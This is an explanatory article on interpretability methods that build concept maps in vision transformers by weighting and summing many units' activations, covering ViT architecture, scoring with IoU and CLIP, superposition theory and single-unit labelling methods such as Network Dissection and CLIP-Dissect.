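# Locating learned visual concepts in vision transformers by combining the activations of many units

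## Vision transformers, units and concept maps

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a long list of numbers, and updates those lists layer by layer. It then uses them to produce an output, such as which of a thousand labels best fits the image. Nobody specifies during training which numbers should stand for a fin or for wood grain, so researchers who want to know what a trained network has learned have to search its numbers for concepts. A concept here is an object, part of an object, colour or material that a person can name in an image. If a photograph contains a fish, researchers often also want to know which positions inside the network represent "fish" and whether those positions match the fish's location in the picture.

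The simplest way to locate a concept in an image is to pick one unit, read its activation at every patch, and draw the values as a map. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) reports that these maps tend to be noisy in vision transformers, and that a weighted sum of maps from many units locates concepts more accurately. To judge that result, readers need to know what the activations are and what counts as locating a concept.

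### One image through ViT-B/16

The architecture comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. ViT-B/16 is their "Base" size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear projection maps them to a vector, called the patch token, that also happens to have 768 numbers. The model adds a learned position vector to each token, since nothing else would distinguish the top left patch from the bottom right one. The position vectors start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches have similar position vectors after training. The model also adds a CLS token (for "class"), which doesn't correspond to any patch. The classifier uses the final state of this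 token to choose a label.

The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each of which consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block.

An attention block lets tokens exchange information. It computes three shorter vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension, measures how well the two match. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token that supplied the query receives the weighted sum of all the values. Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel on vectors of 64 numbers. A final projection combines their outputs back into a vector of 768 numbers for each token.

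A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one token at a time, using the same weights at every patch. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden values, passes each value through a smooth nonlinear function, and compresses the results back to 768 numbers.

Neither block overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what was already there, so the token at position p after layer L is

$$z_L(p) = z_0(p) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(p) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(p)\right).$$

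Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as the shared channel through which a transformer's components communicate. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split a token into contributions from individual blocks. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, 2026) explains that attention moves information between tokens, while MLPs act on individual tokens. This matters for concept maps because attention must have brought any information about the fish that a sky token contains. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trains vision transformers with an adjustable bottleneck on everything attention writes into the residual stream. At the tight end of the range, the model processes every patch independently.

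### Residual channels, hidden neurons and CNN channels

The literature uses "neuron" for at least three things, and a finding about one may not apply to the others. "Unit" is a safer word for a single coordinate of a layer's activations, as long as the writer specifies the layer and the kind of unit.

A residual channel is one of the 768 coordinates of a token. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2022) uses "neuron" to mean a residual channel. Kuroki and Yamasaki's vision transformer results also concern residual channels, because their activations are the outputs of an encoder block (a whole layer). A residual channel keeps its identity across layers. For example, the value of coordinate 300 after layer 9 is its value after layer 3 plus whatever the six attention blocks and six MLP blocks in between have added.

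An MLP hidden neuron is one of the 3,072 values in the middle of an MLP block, and it exists only inside its own layer. ViT-B/16 has 36,864 of these neurons. An active neuron adds a multiple of a fixed 768-number vector to the token, so it can change many residual channels at once. Because all these neurons and 144 attention heads write to the same 768 coordinates, a single coordinate is unlikely to carry only one concept, even without superposition (the storing of more features than there are dimensions).

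The third kind of unit comes from convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older standard architecture for images. A CNN slides small learned filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of values, called a channel, that already serves as a map. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored units of this kind against human-labelled concepts. In early layers, each value in a channel can depend only on a small neighbourhood of pixels, which is not guaranteed for transformer units.

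### From tokens to a map

To get a comparable grid from a transformer, researchers drop the CLS token, take coordinate k from each of the 196 patch tokens, and arrange the values in 14 rows of 14, matching the patches' positions in the image. This grid is the activation map of unit k, written A_k, and A_k(p) is its value at patch p. MLP hidden neurons also have one value per patch, so their activation maps are made the same way.

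The map must then be enlarged to image size to overlay it on the photograph. Bau and colleagues did this for CNNs by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a weighted average of the nearest grid values. Interpolation makes the map look smoother but adds no information. For example, it will not recover the outline of a fishing line two pixels wide, because each cell of the map covers 16 by 16 pixels.

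Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, call these rearranged values "quasi-activations" and claim only an "approximate spatial alignment" for them. This caution is fair, because laying the tokens out on a grid assumes that token 57 in layer 12 is still related to patch 57, which the architecture does not guarantee.

### How far a late token still belongs to its patch

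The classic evidence that tokens in a vision transformer's final block roughly keep their spatial positions comes from *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021). The study compared single tokens from the final block with the input patches at every location, using centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same collection of images. Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch. Tokens from the edge matched their own patch less clearly and also resembled other edge positions. In a ResNet, a widely used CNN, the final features at a given position were much less specific to that position.

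The residual stream explains much of this. Raghu and colleagues measured how much the sum carried forward and the block's new output each contributed to the length of a token's vector. For patch tokens in the second half of the network, most of the length came from the sum carried forward. When they trained models without the skip connection at one block, the representations before and after that block had little in common.

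Training also affects how well patch tokens preserve location. Some vision transformers have no CLS token and classify from the average of all patch tokens. Raghu and colleagues found significantly weaker localisation in a model of this type. A simple classifier could predict the image's label from one patch token about as well as from all of them together, which suggests that every late token held much the same global content. In the CLS version, the classifier did poorly with single patch tokens. This makes the CLS version better suited to concept maps, because a token that summarises the image poorly is more likely to describe its own patch.

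These results are averages over thousands of images, so a particular token can still contain plenty of information from other parts of the image. In Raghu and colleagues' models, every attention head in the highest layers gathered information from across the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues traced attention weights back to the input and concluded that background tokens also contain information about the object, though less than the object's own tokens do. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, across patches from 1,000 images, self-attention layers markedly raise the similarity between patch tokens and the CLS token.

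*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) proves a bound on how far patch tokens can remain from the CLS token in an idealised network that has no MLPs or learned projections and in which the CLS vector doubles at every layer. If every patch token gives the CLS token at least a share ε of its attention in every layer, then after ℓ layers each patch token's distance from the CLS vector, relative to that vector's length, is at most (1 − ε/2)^ℓ times its starting value. With ε = 0.1 and 12 layers, the factor is about 0.54, though the real distance could be smaller. The result shows a steady drift towards global content but does not establish how much local content survives in a trained model.

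The earlier account has mostly held up. *Beyond Compression* (2026) still attributes the preservation of spatial information to residual connections, but adds that large models can develop high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with abnormally long vectors that represent the content at their position less faithfully.

### Represented, decisive, attended to

Two heat maps of the same photograph can differ and both be correct, because one may show where a concept appears and the other which pixels drove a prediction. Heat maps are rarely labelled with which of these they show. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of an angler holding his catch as "tench", a freshwater fish. A concept map for "fish" scores each position for that concept, so it should cover the animal. If most tench in the training photographs were in somebody's hands, the label may have depended heavily on the angler's fingers,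 and a map of the pixels that drove the prediction should cover those.

A saliency map shows which pixels are behind a prediction. An attention map shows the weights from an attention block, commonly those the CLS token gives each patch in the last layer. Reading an attention map as a saliency map assumes that the CLS token collects its final features from the most relevant patches. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) calls this the patch integration assumption and describes how it has been used to link a model's behaviour to image regions. But the tokens have already mixed by the last layer. A large weight on a patch of sky shows that the CLS token drew on the token at that position, whose content may have come from a fish elsewhere in the image several layers earlier. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025)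 therefore concludes that attention weights alone do not reliably reflect a token's contribution to the prediction. Even so, in medical imaging, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* that attention maps generally beat Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, but lost to attribution methods designed for transformers.

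A unit may match the outline of every fish in a dataset even if the classifier does not use that unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection to Network Dissection, which does not show whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept. A good score for a concept map is evidence of where the information is located, but testing whether the model relies on that information requires an intervention.

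### Masks, overlap and CLIP

Scoring a concept map requires a ground truth, usually a segmentation mask, which is a human-made outline of the pixels that belong to a concept. Bau and colleagues assembled the Broden dataset for this purpose, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and materials to objects and whole scenes. One pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once, so maps for different concepts can overlap.

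The standard measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU). One keeps only the map's values above some threshold, then divides the area that the resulting region and the mask share by the area that at least one of them covers. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement. Say the fish covers 40 of the 196 cells, the thresholded map marks 30 cells, and 20 of those are on the fish. The union is 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 cells, and the IoU is 20/50 = 0.40. A map that marks the entire image still scores 40/196, about 0.20, and would score higher if the fish were bigger, so a raw IoU means little unless one knows roughly what a useless map would score on the same image.

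There is also more than one way to combine IoU across images. Suppose a second photograph has a small fish of 4 cells, and the map marks 4 cells and gets 3 of them right, for an IoU of 3/5 = 0.60. The mean IoU over the two images is 0.50. Network Dissection instead adds up the intersections and unions over a whole dataset before dividing. Here that gives 23/55, about 0.42, because larger regions contribute more to the sums.

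Masks take a lot of work to make, so many recent methods get their concepts from a vision-language model instead, which places images and texts in one space where their similarity can be measured. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder each output a vector in the shared space. For each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each image with its own text and lowers it for the roughly one billion mismatched combinations. Anyone can then score a photograph against "a photo of a fish" without training a fish detector. The score applies to the whole photograph, so it does not by itself locate anything.

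Kuroki and Yamasaki use two ViT-B/16 models in their vision transformer experiments. One of CLIP's image encoders supplies the knowledge of concepts, and a separate classifier is the model under study.

### The general form of fusion

Fusion builds a concept map from many activation maps by giving each unit a weight and adding up:

$$M(p) = \sum_k w_k A_k(p).$$

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) point out in *Net2Vec* that a single-unit map is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Weights can also be negative, which may account for much of the benefit of combining units. For example, one unit might have values of 0.9 on the fish, 0.8 on the water and 0.1 on the boat, and a second unit 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The first is high on both the fish and the water, and the second is highest on the water, so neither separates the two well enough to be useful. Subtracting the second from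 the first leaves 0.8 on the fish, 0.1 on the water and −0.1 on the boat.

For residual channels, A_k(p) is coordinate k of the token at p, so M(p) is the dot product of that token with the list of weights. The weights therefore define a direction in the 768-dimensional space of tokens, and M(p) measures how far each patch token extends along it. A single residual channel corresponds to a direction along one coordinate axis.

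Fong and Vedaldi threshold each channel before weighting it, which discards the difference between a strong and a very strong response, whereas Mikriukov and colleagues weight the raw values. What a fused map shows depends more on where the weights come from than on the arithmetic. Grad-CAM, for example, uses the same kind of sum but produces a saliency map, because its weights come from the gradient of a class score, that is, from how much the score for a class such as "tench" would change if the unit's values changed.

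Each single unit corresponds to one possible choice of weights in the formula. If a researcher searches all possible weights for those that best fit a set of masks, the fused map will therefore fit those masks at least as well as the best single unit does. Comparing fused and single-unit maps is informative only on images that were not used to choose the weights, or when the weights come from a source other than masks, such as CLIP.

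## Theory: why a concept can be spread over many units

Fusion can improve on the best single unit for "fish" only if other units carry information about the fish, or about whatever disturbs the best unit. Several theories predict that they do. Most start from the assumption that a network represents each property of its input as a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call these properties features and concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. A feature may or may not be a concept in the sense of something a person can name. If feature j has strength f_j(p) at patch p and direction d_j, then the token is

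$$z(p) = \sum_j f_j(p)\, d_j + \xi(p),$$

where ξ(p) is whatever the features leave out. A unit is clean if one feature direction has a component along its axis and no others do. The theories differ over why this should be rare.

### Three colours in two units

Superposition is the best-known explanation. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours in two units. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), each 120 degrees from the other two.

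With two units, fusion reads out a colour at a patch by taking the dot product of the patch's two values with that colour's direction. For green, the readout is −0.5 times unit 1 plus 0.87 times unit 2.

| Patch contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Red readout | Green readout | Blue readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
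| blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map of unit 1 is bright on red patches and equally dark on green and blue ones, so it does not distinguish green from blue. The map of unit 2 is bright on green, dark on blue, and the same on red patches as on empty ones. Someone who looked only at the brightest patches would call unit 2 a green detector. The green readout does better. It is 1 on green patches and −0.5 on red and blue ones, so setting negative values to zero leaves a perfect map of green. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this recovery is exact at any feature strength if only one feature is active.

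When a patch contains both red and green, each colour's readout drops to 0.5, because each cancels half of the other. A threshold of 0.6 would remove that patch from both maps. If all three colours are present at equal strength, they cancel completely, and no method can distinguish the patch from an empty one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a dark red and a salmon pink have the same two values.

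For any set of fusion weights w, the map of feature i splits into three parts:

$$M(p) = \underbrace{(w\cdot d_i)\,f_i(p)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(w\cdot d_j)\,f_j(p)}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{w\cdot\xi(p)}_{\text{residual}}.$$

In a single-unit map, the interference depends on how much the other features' directions overlap with that unit's axis, which was not chosen to fit the concept.

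### Why interference can be worth it

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress n synthetic features into m hidden values, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild them. The output was ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The networks represented the m most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the rest when features were usually present, but represented more than m features in overlapping directions when features were rare. Networks without the ReLU never did this, because the interference from an extra feature always increased their error more than representing that feature reduced it.

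Rare features can share storage with little error, as a calculation by Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose a network has one number in which to store two features, each present with probability p, and stores the first minus the second. A ReLU readout fails only when both are present, so the expected total squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an error of p. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 for storing both features and 0.05 for storing only one.

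In the same example, the best linear readout of that one number explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A fused concept map is a linear readout, so it contains the interference, and only a threshold applied afterwards can remove some of it.

In a real token, any one feature can interfere much less than in the colour example. Among n directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), a limit called the Welch bound. This limit is 0.5 for three colours in two units but only about 0.034 for 7,680 features in 768 dimensions. If ten other features of equal strength had overlaps of that size with random signs, they would typically shift a readout by about 0.11.

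It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites some suggestive observations, such as the growing share of polysemantic units (units that respond to several unrelated concepts) in the later layers of InceptionV1, a CNN, but polysemantic units may have other causes.

### Rotation, and why residual channels are worse placed than MLP neurons

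Two units are enough to represent two features in directions at right angles. Suppose "fish" has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "water" has the direction (0.71, −0.71). Both units are still polysemantic, because unit 1 responds equally to both features and unit 2 responds positively to fish and negatively to water. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives 1 for fish and 0 for water, so the presence of water does not change the fish score. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between feature directions, which a rotation preserves, and not by how the units respond.

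Features have a reason to line up with the axes in some kinds of unit but not others. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately. If that function is a ReLU and two hidden neurons have the values (1, −1), the output is (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the axes are special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It may encourage features to line up with neurons, though their toy networks show that superposition can still mix features together.

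Residual channels have no such nonlinearity of their own. Each block multiplies the token by a full matrix W_in and adds its result back through another, W_out. For any rotation R, suppose every W_out is replaced with RW_out and every W_in with W_inRᵀ. Each token z then becomes Rz, which changes the channel values but not the model's outputs, since W_inRᵀRz = W_inz. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) infer in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a feature should spread over all d channels, with about 1/√d of its magnitude in each. For ViT-B/16 that is 0.036, so a single channel would contain very little of any one concept.

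Their measurements did not fully fit the argument. In a language model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels in a typical layer reached extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with heavy tails. If feature directions were random relative to the axes, the channel values within a token should have a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations. So the axes were special for at least some of the content.

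The likely cause is Adam, the algorithm commonly used to train transformers, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out rounding errors and layer normalisation (a rescaling step before each block) but did not prove that Adam was the cause. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a small matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while plain gradient descent gave the same solution apart from rounding error.

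This alignment is probably partial, and perhaps limited mostly to a few extreme channels. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine language models that share an architecture but were trained separately, and finds that their residual streams differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. If most features had lined up with channels, the models should have differed mainly in which feature went to which channel.

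*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from vision. It used a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary) to find 32,000 concept directions in the 768-dimensional tokens of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The directions were spread over many channels, but this is partly a result of the method, which only allows directions that are averages of real activations. A direction along a single channel could appear only if some average of real tokens were close to zero in every other channel.

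### Chance collisions during training

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that units can become polysemantic even when a network has enough units for every feature. Before training, the weights are random, so some unit will happen to respond slightly more strongly than the others to a given feature. Training can then increase that difference. If the same unit happens to respond most strongly to two features, it may end up representing both.

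Such collisions are common even in wide layers. If each of 200 features starts strongest on a random one of 3,072 hidden neurons, about six pairs will share a neuron on average. According to Shi and colleagues, the collisions in this work's models persist because of noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations. Whether a collision persists may also depend on which features occur together. Features that often appear in the same input would interfere if they shared a neuron, so training would tend to separate them, whereas features that never appear together can share one without interfering. Fish and water appear together in many photographs, so I expect fewer lasting collisions between them than between fish and pianos.

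### Telling the causes apart

A list of the concepts a unit responds to is compatible with all of these explanations. To demonstrate superposition, a researcher has to recover more features than the layer has dimensions. If rotation is the whole explanation, a residual stream with 768 channels holds at most 768 features, and some rotation would make each channel represent only one feature.

Images in which two concepts share a patch could also help distinguish pure rotation from superposition. Adding water to a fish patch leaves the readout along the fish direction unchanged under pure rotation, but under superposition it shifts the readout by an amount that depends on the angle between the fish and water directions. In a trained network, the result would be hard to interpret because earlier layers may already have responded to the combination of fish and water.

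Widening the layer should eliminate polysemantic units that come from a shortage of dimensions once every feature has room, but it only makes chance collisions rarer. In the example with 200 features, doubling the number of neurons would reduce the expected number of pairs of features that share a neuron from about six to about three.

These tests are feasible in toy networks, where researchers create the features themselves. Nobody knows how many features a trained vision transformer has. Fel and colleagues chose to use 32,000 directions for DINOv2, so that number is not an estimate of how many features the model has. Most of the directions were nearly at right angles to each other, but some formed tight clusters, with more overlap than random directions would have. The directions would have been spread more evenly if the network had been optimized only to fit as many features as possible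 into a small space.

The cause of the spread also affects how much fusion can achieve. A weighted combination of units can undo a rotation completely, but it leaves some interference under superposition. If two concepts put all their signal on the same neuron, the other units add no information, and only the sign of that neuron's response could separate the two.

### What averaging and subtracting can gain

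Fusion can also help for a statistical reason that does not depend on where the mixing comes from. Let δ be the difference between a unit's mean activation on fish patches and its mean elsewhere, and let σ be the standard deviation of everything else that moves the unit. The signal-to-noise ratio of its map is δ/σ. Now average k units that all have the same δ and σ. The signal is still δ. If the noise is independent across units, its variance falls to σ²/k, so the ratio becomes

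$$\mathrm{SNR}_k = \sqrt{k}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

Averaging 25 such units gives a map five times as clear as a single unit's.

Noise in a network is unlikely to be independent, because one stray feature can move many units at once. If every pair of units has noise correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, and

$$\mathrm{SNR}_k = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}\quad\text{as } k\to\infty.$$

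With ρ = 0.1, 25 units give a gain of 2.7 instead of 5, and adding more units cannot raise the gain above about 3.2. Most of the benefit of plain averaging therefore comes from the first few dozen units.

Unequal weights can get past this limit, because noise that two units share can be subtracted. Let μ be the list of mean differences, one per unit, and Σ the covariance matrix of the noise. A fused map with weights w has the squared signal-to-noise ratio (w·μ)²/(wᵀΣw). Substituting u = Σ^{1/2}w turns this into (u·Σ^{−1/2}μ)²/(u·u). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when u is proportional to Σ^{−1/2}μ, which gives

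$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}^2_{\max} = \mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

Statisticians know these weights as Fisher's linear discriminant.

An example with two units illustrates the formula. Suppose both have noise variance 1 and their noise correlation is 0.8. The first unit's mean activation differs by 1 between fish and non-fish patches, and the second unit's mean is the same for both. The best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), and they raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 1.67. The second unit helps because it shares noise with the first, so subtracting a multiple of it removes some of that noise from the map. A plain average of the two would lower the ratio to 0.53.

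If the second unit has a mean difference of 0.5, the best weights are proportional to (0.6, −0.3). The second unit's weight is still negative, even though the unit responds more strongly to fish than to other things. A method that picks the units most associated with a concept and adds their activations would get this sign wrong.

The formula also explains why the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction in which the network stores it. In the colour example, when red and blue are equally common, the best weights for green lie along green's own direction. If red is common and blue is very rare, the best weights move towards (0, 1). At (0, 1), red scores 0, green 0.87 and blue −0.87, and a threshold removes the blue.

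These gains assume that Σ and μ are known. For 768 channels, Σ has 295,296 distinct entries, which a researcher must estimate from patches that are far from independent, since neighbouring patches often show the same thing. Weights fitted to too little data will partly fit chance patterns in it, and cruder weights may then do better on new images.

### Concepts as regions

So far we have treated a concept as a direction, where a larger projection onto that direction means more of the concept. Fel and colleagues formalize this view as the linear representation hypothesis, under which each token is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and any two directions in the dictionary are nearly at right angles. The clusters they found in DINOv2 fit this hypothesis poorly, and they propose an alternative.

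The argument for the Minkowski representation hypothesis starts from attention. A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so its output for each token lies inside the convex hull of the value vectors, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The block then adds the outputs of its heads. A Minkowski sum is the set of points one can reach by taking one point from each of several regions and adding them. The hypothesis is that tokens lie in such a sum and that the corners of each region are landmarks. The token for a brown rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals, a point near "brown" in a region for colours and a point near "fluffy" in a region for textures.

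The mathematics holds for the output of an attention block, but a token also contains the outputs of MLP blocks, and the value vectors change with every image. The case for the hypothesis therefore rests on three observations about DINOv2's tokens:

- Straight lines between tokens leave the area where real tokens lie, while paths that hop between neighbouring tokens stay close to it.
- About ten landmarks per image rebuild the tokens as well as the sparse autoencoder does, or better.
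- The landmarks' weights fall into blocks, as they should if landmarks belong to separate regions.

The first observation is a problem for the proposal, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. Fel and colleagues suggest that the paths run along the faces of the regions, which would mean that tokens fill only part of the available space. If the landmarks are fitted to each image, they have an advantage in the second comparison, because the autoencoder has to use the same dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues call the proposal a working hypothesis, which seems right.

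If this theory is correct, fixed fusion weights would still work for some concepts. Each corner of a convex region scores highest along some direction, so a threshold on that score can pick out the tokens near the corner. But the other regions also contribute to the score. A token at the "rabbit" corner cannot become any more rabbit-like, so any higher score must come from something else, such as its colour. Concepts in the middle of a region are harder to pick out. If grey lies between black and white, any threshold along that line that includes grey also includes black or white.

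Fel and colleagues also prove that the final tokens alone do not generally determine which regions produced them. Recovering the regions would require other information, such as attention weights or the outputs of individual heads.

### Concepts as curved surfaces

Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scalars*, define a concept as a manifold, a surface in activation space that may curve, rather than as a straight direction. They looked for such surfaces in four vision transformers of the same size but with different training. Their method compresses the tokens to fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, then groups densely packed tokens. It scores each token by how strongly it belongs to each group.

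To test the definition, Vielhaben and colleagues assumed that adjacent layers of a network should have the most similar concepts, and counted how often this was true under each definition. For patch tokens, curved concepts scored between 0.90 and 1 on the four models. Single linear directions scored 0.45 on the supervised model, 0.60 on MAE (trained to fill in missing pixels), 0.90 on CLIP and 1 on DINO, where they scored higher than curved concepts.

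Simple round clusters scored 0.81 to 1, never more than 0.10 below the curved concepts. With eleven layers per model, 0.10 is about one layer. The test therefore gives some support to treating concepts as groups of nearby tokens, but little to the claim that the groups are curved. It also measures how well a definition works for comparing layers, not how well it locates an object such as a fish. The study averaged patch tokens over four-by-four blocks, which are too coarse to follow an outline, and the clustering left many of the averaged tokens unassigned as noise.

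Curvature would matter for fusion because one set of weights measures position along one straight line. Suppose that the tokens for "fish" form a half circle as the animal turns from facing left, through facing the camera, to facing right. Weights that point at the middle of the arc give a score of 1 to a fish facing the camera, 0.5 to one 60 degrees from the middle, and 0 to one at either end. The map would be blank for a fish in full profile even though the network represents it well. Weights chosen separately for each image could follow the curve.

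## Matching concepts to single units, and the first tests of combinations

Researchers tried to label individual units with concepts before anyone fused units. Their methods produce the single-unit maps that a fused map must outperform. Most of this work used CNNs, so its results apply only partly to vision transformers.

### Labels from masks

Network Dissection treats each channel of a CNN as if it were an attempt to outline a concept, and measures how good the outline is. Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network and collect the values of channel k at all positions in all images. They then find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of these values exceed:

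$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

They enlarge the channel's map to image size, mark the pixels above T_k, and compute the IoU between the marked region and each concept's masks over the whole dataset. The sums leave out images that have no labels in the concept's category, so a wood detector isn't penalized for photographs that nobody has labelled for materials. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the channel with the one that has the highest IoU.

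The fixed threshold keeps IoU scores low, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. Suppose a concept covers 5% of the area and the channel marks 0.5% of it. Even if every marked pixel is on the concept, the IoU is only 0.10. Marking pixels at random would give about 0.005. To reach 0.04, about 42% of the marked area must be on the concept. A "fish detector" that meets the cut-off is therefore clearly better than chance, but more than half of what it marks may be something else.

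Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early CNN, which they had trained to recognise places. This replaced the layer's 256 channels with 256 mixtures of them. Although the rotation lost no information, the mixtures detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels did.

This doesn't count against fusion, because a random mixture of channels is very different from one fitted to a concept. It does explain why single channels were a sensible place to start in CNNs. A rotation should do less damage in a transformer's residual stream, where theory predicts that concepts align less with the axes.

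### Labels from CLIP

Network Dissection can only find concepts that somebody has outlined in its images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed this restriction by using CLIP to estimate what each image contains. It needs a collection of images, which can be unlabelled, and a list of candidate concepts, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every image against every word. The method also records one number per image for the unit under study, usually the mean of its activation map, and labels the unit with the word whose CLIP scores best match these numbers across the collection.

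A lot depends on how one measures the match. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the 1,000 output units of ResNet-50, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for one ImageNet class. Cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers picked the right class for only 16% of the units, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. Their preferred measure uses only the 100 images with the highest activations, and it picked the right class for 95%. For concept t and unit k it is

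$$s(t,k) = \sum_{x}\log\bigl(1 - q_k(x)\,(1 - p(t\mid x))\bigr) - \log p(t).$$

Here p(t|x) is the probability CLIP assigns to concept t for image x, out of all the concepts in the list. The factor q_k(x) is an assumed probability that x is an example of the unit's concept. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. This factor prevents a single image with p(t|x) close to zero from ruling out a concept. If the hundredth image doesn't fit the concept, the score drops by at most 3.5, and if the most activating image doesn't fit, it drops by at most 6.2. The last term penalises words that fit the top images of many units, because the score would otherwise favour vague labels.

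CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled 58% of 267 output units in a network trained to recognise places, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, even though Network Dissection used human-made labels.

However, taking the mean of the activation map discards the location of the response, which Oikarinen and Weng call the method's main limitation. If most fish photographs in the collection also show water, a water unit could easily be labelled "fish". In the first layer of a ResNet, a unit that was probably detecting stripes was similarly labelled "zebra". The method also missed a unit that responded to white backgrounds. Using the activation map of a unit labelled "fish" to locate fish therefore assumes that the unit responds to the fish themselves, which CLIP-Dissect does not test.

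WWW (Ahn and colleagues, 2024) also labels a unit from the images that activate it most, and uses an adaptive threshold to decide which concepts to keep. Kuroki and Yamasaki use both methods as single-unit baselines for CE-FAM.

### What the labels show in vision transformers

Oikarinen and Weng also applied CLIP-Dissect to the output of the encoder in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. The most interpretable units responded to places such as kitchens and highways, which is odd for a network that learned to label objects. The method may partly explain this. A kitchen fills the whole picture, so averaging over positions loses little, and CLIP's score for the whole image suits a scene better than a small object. Units that respond to scenes are not much use for locating an object such as a fish.

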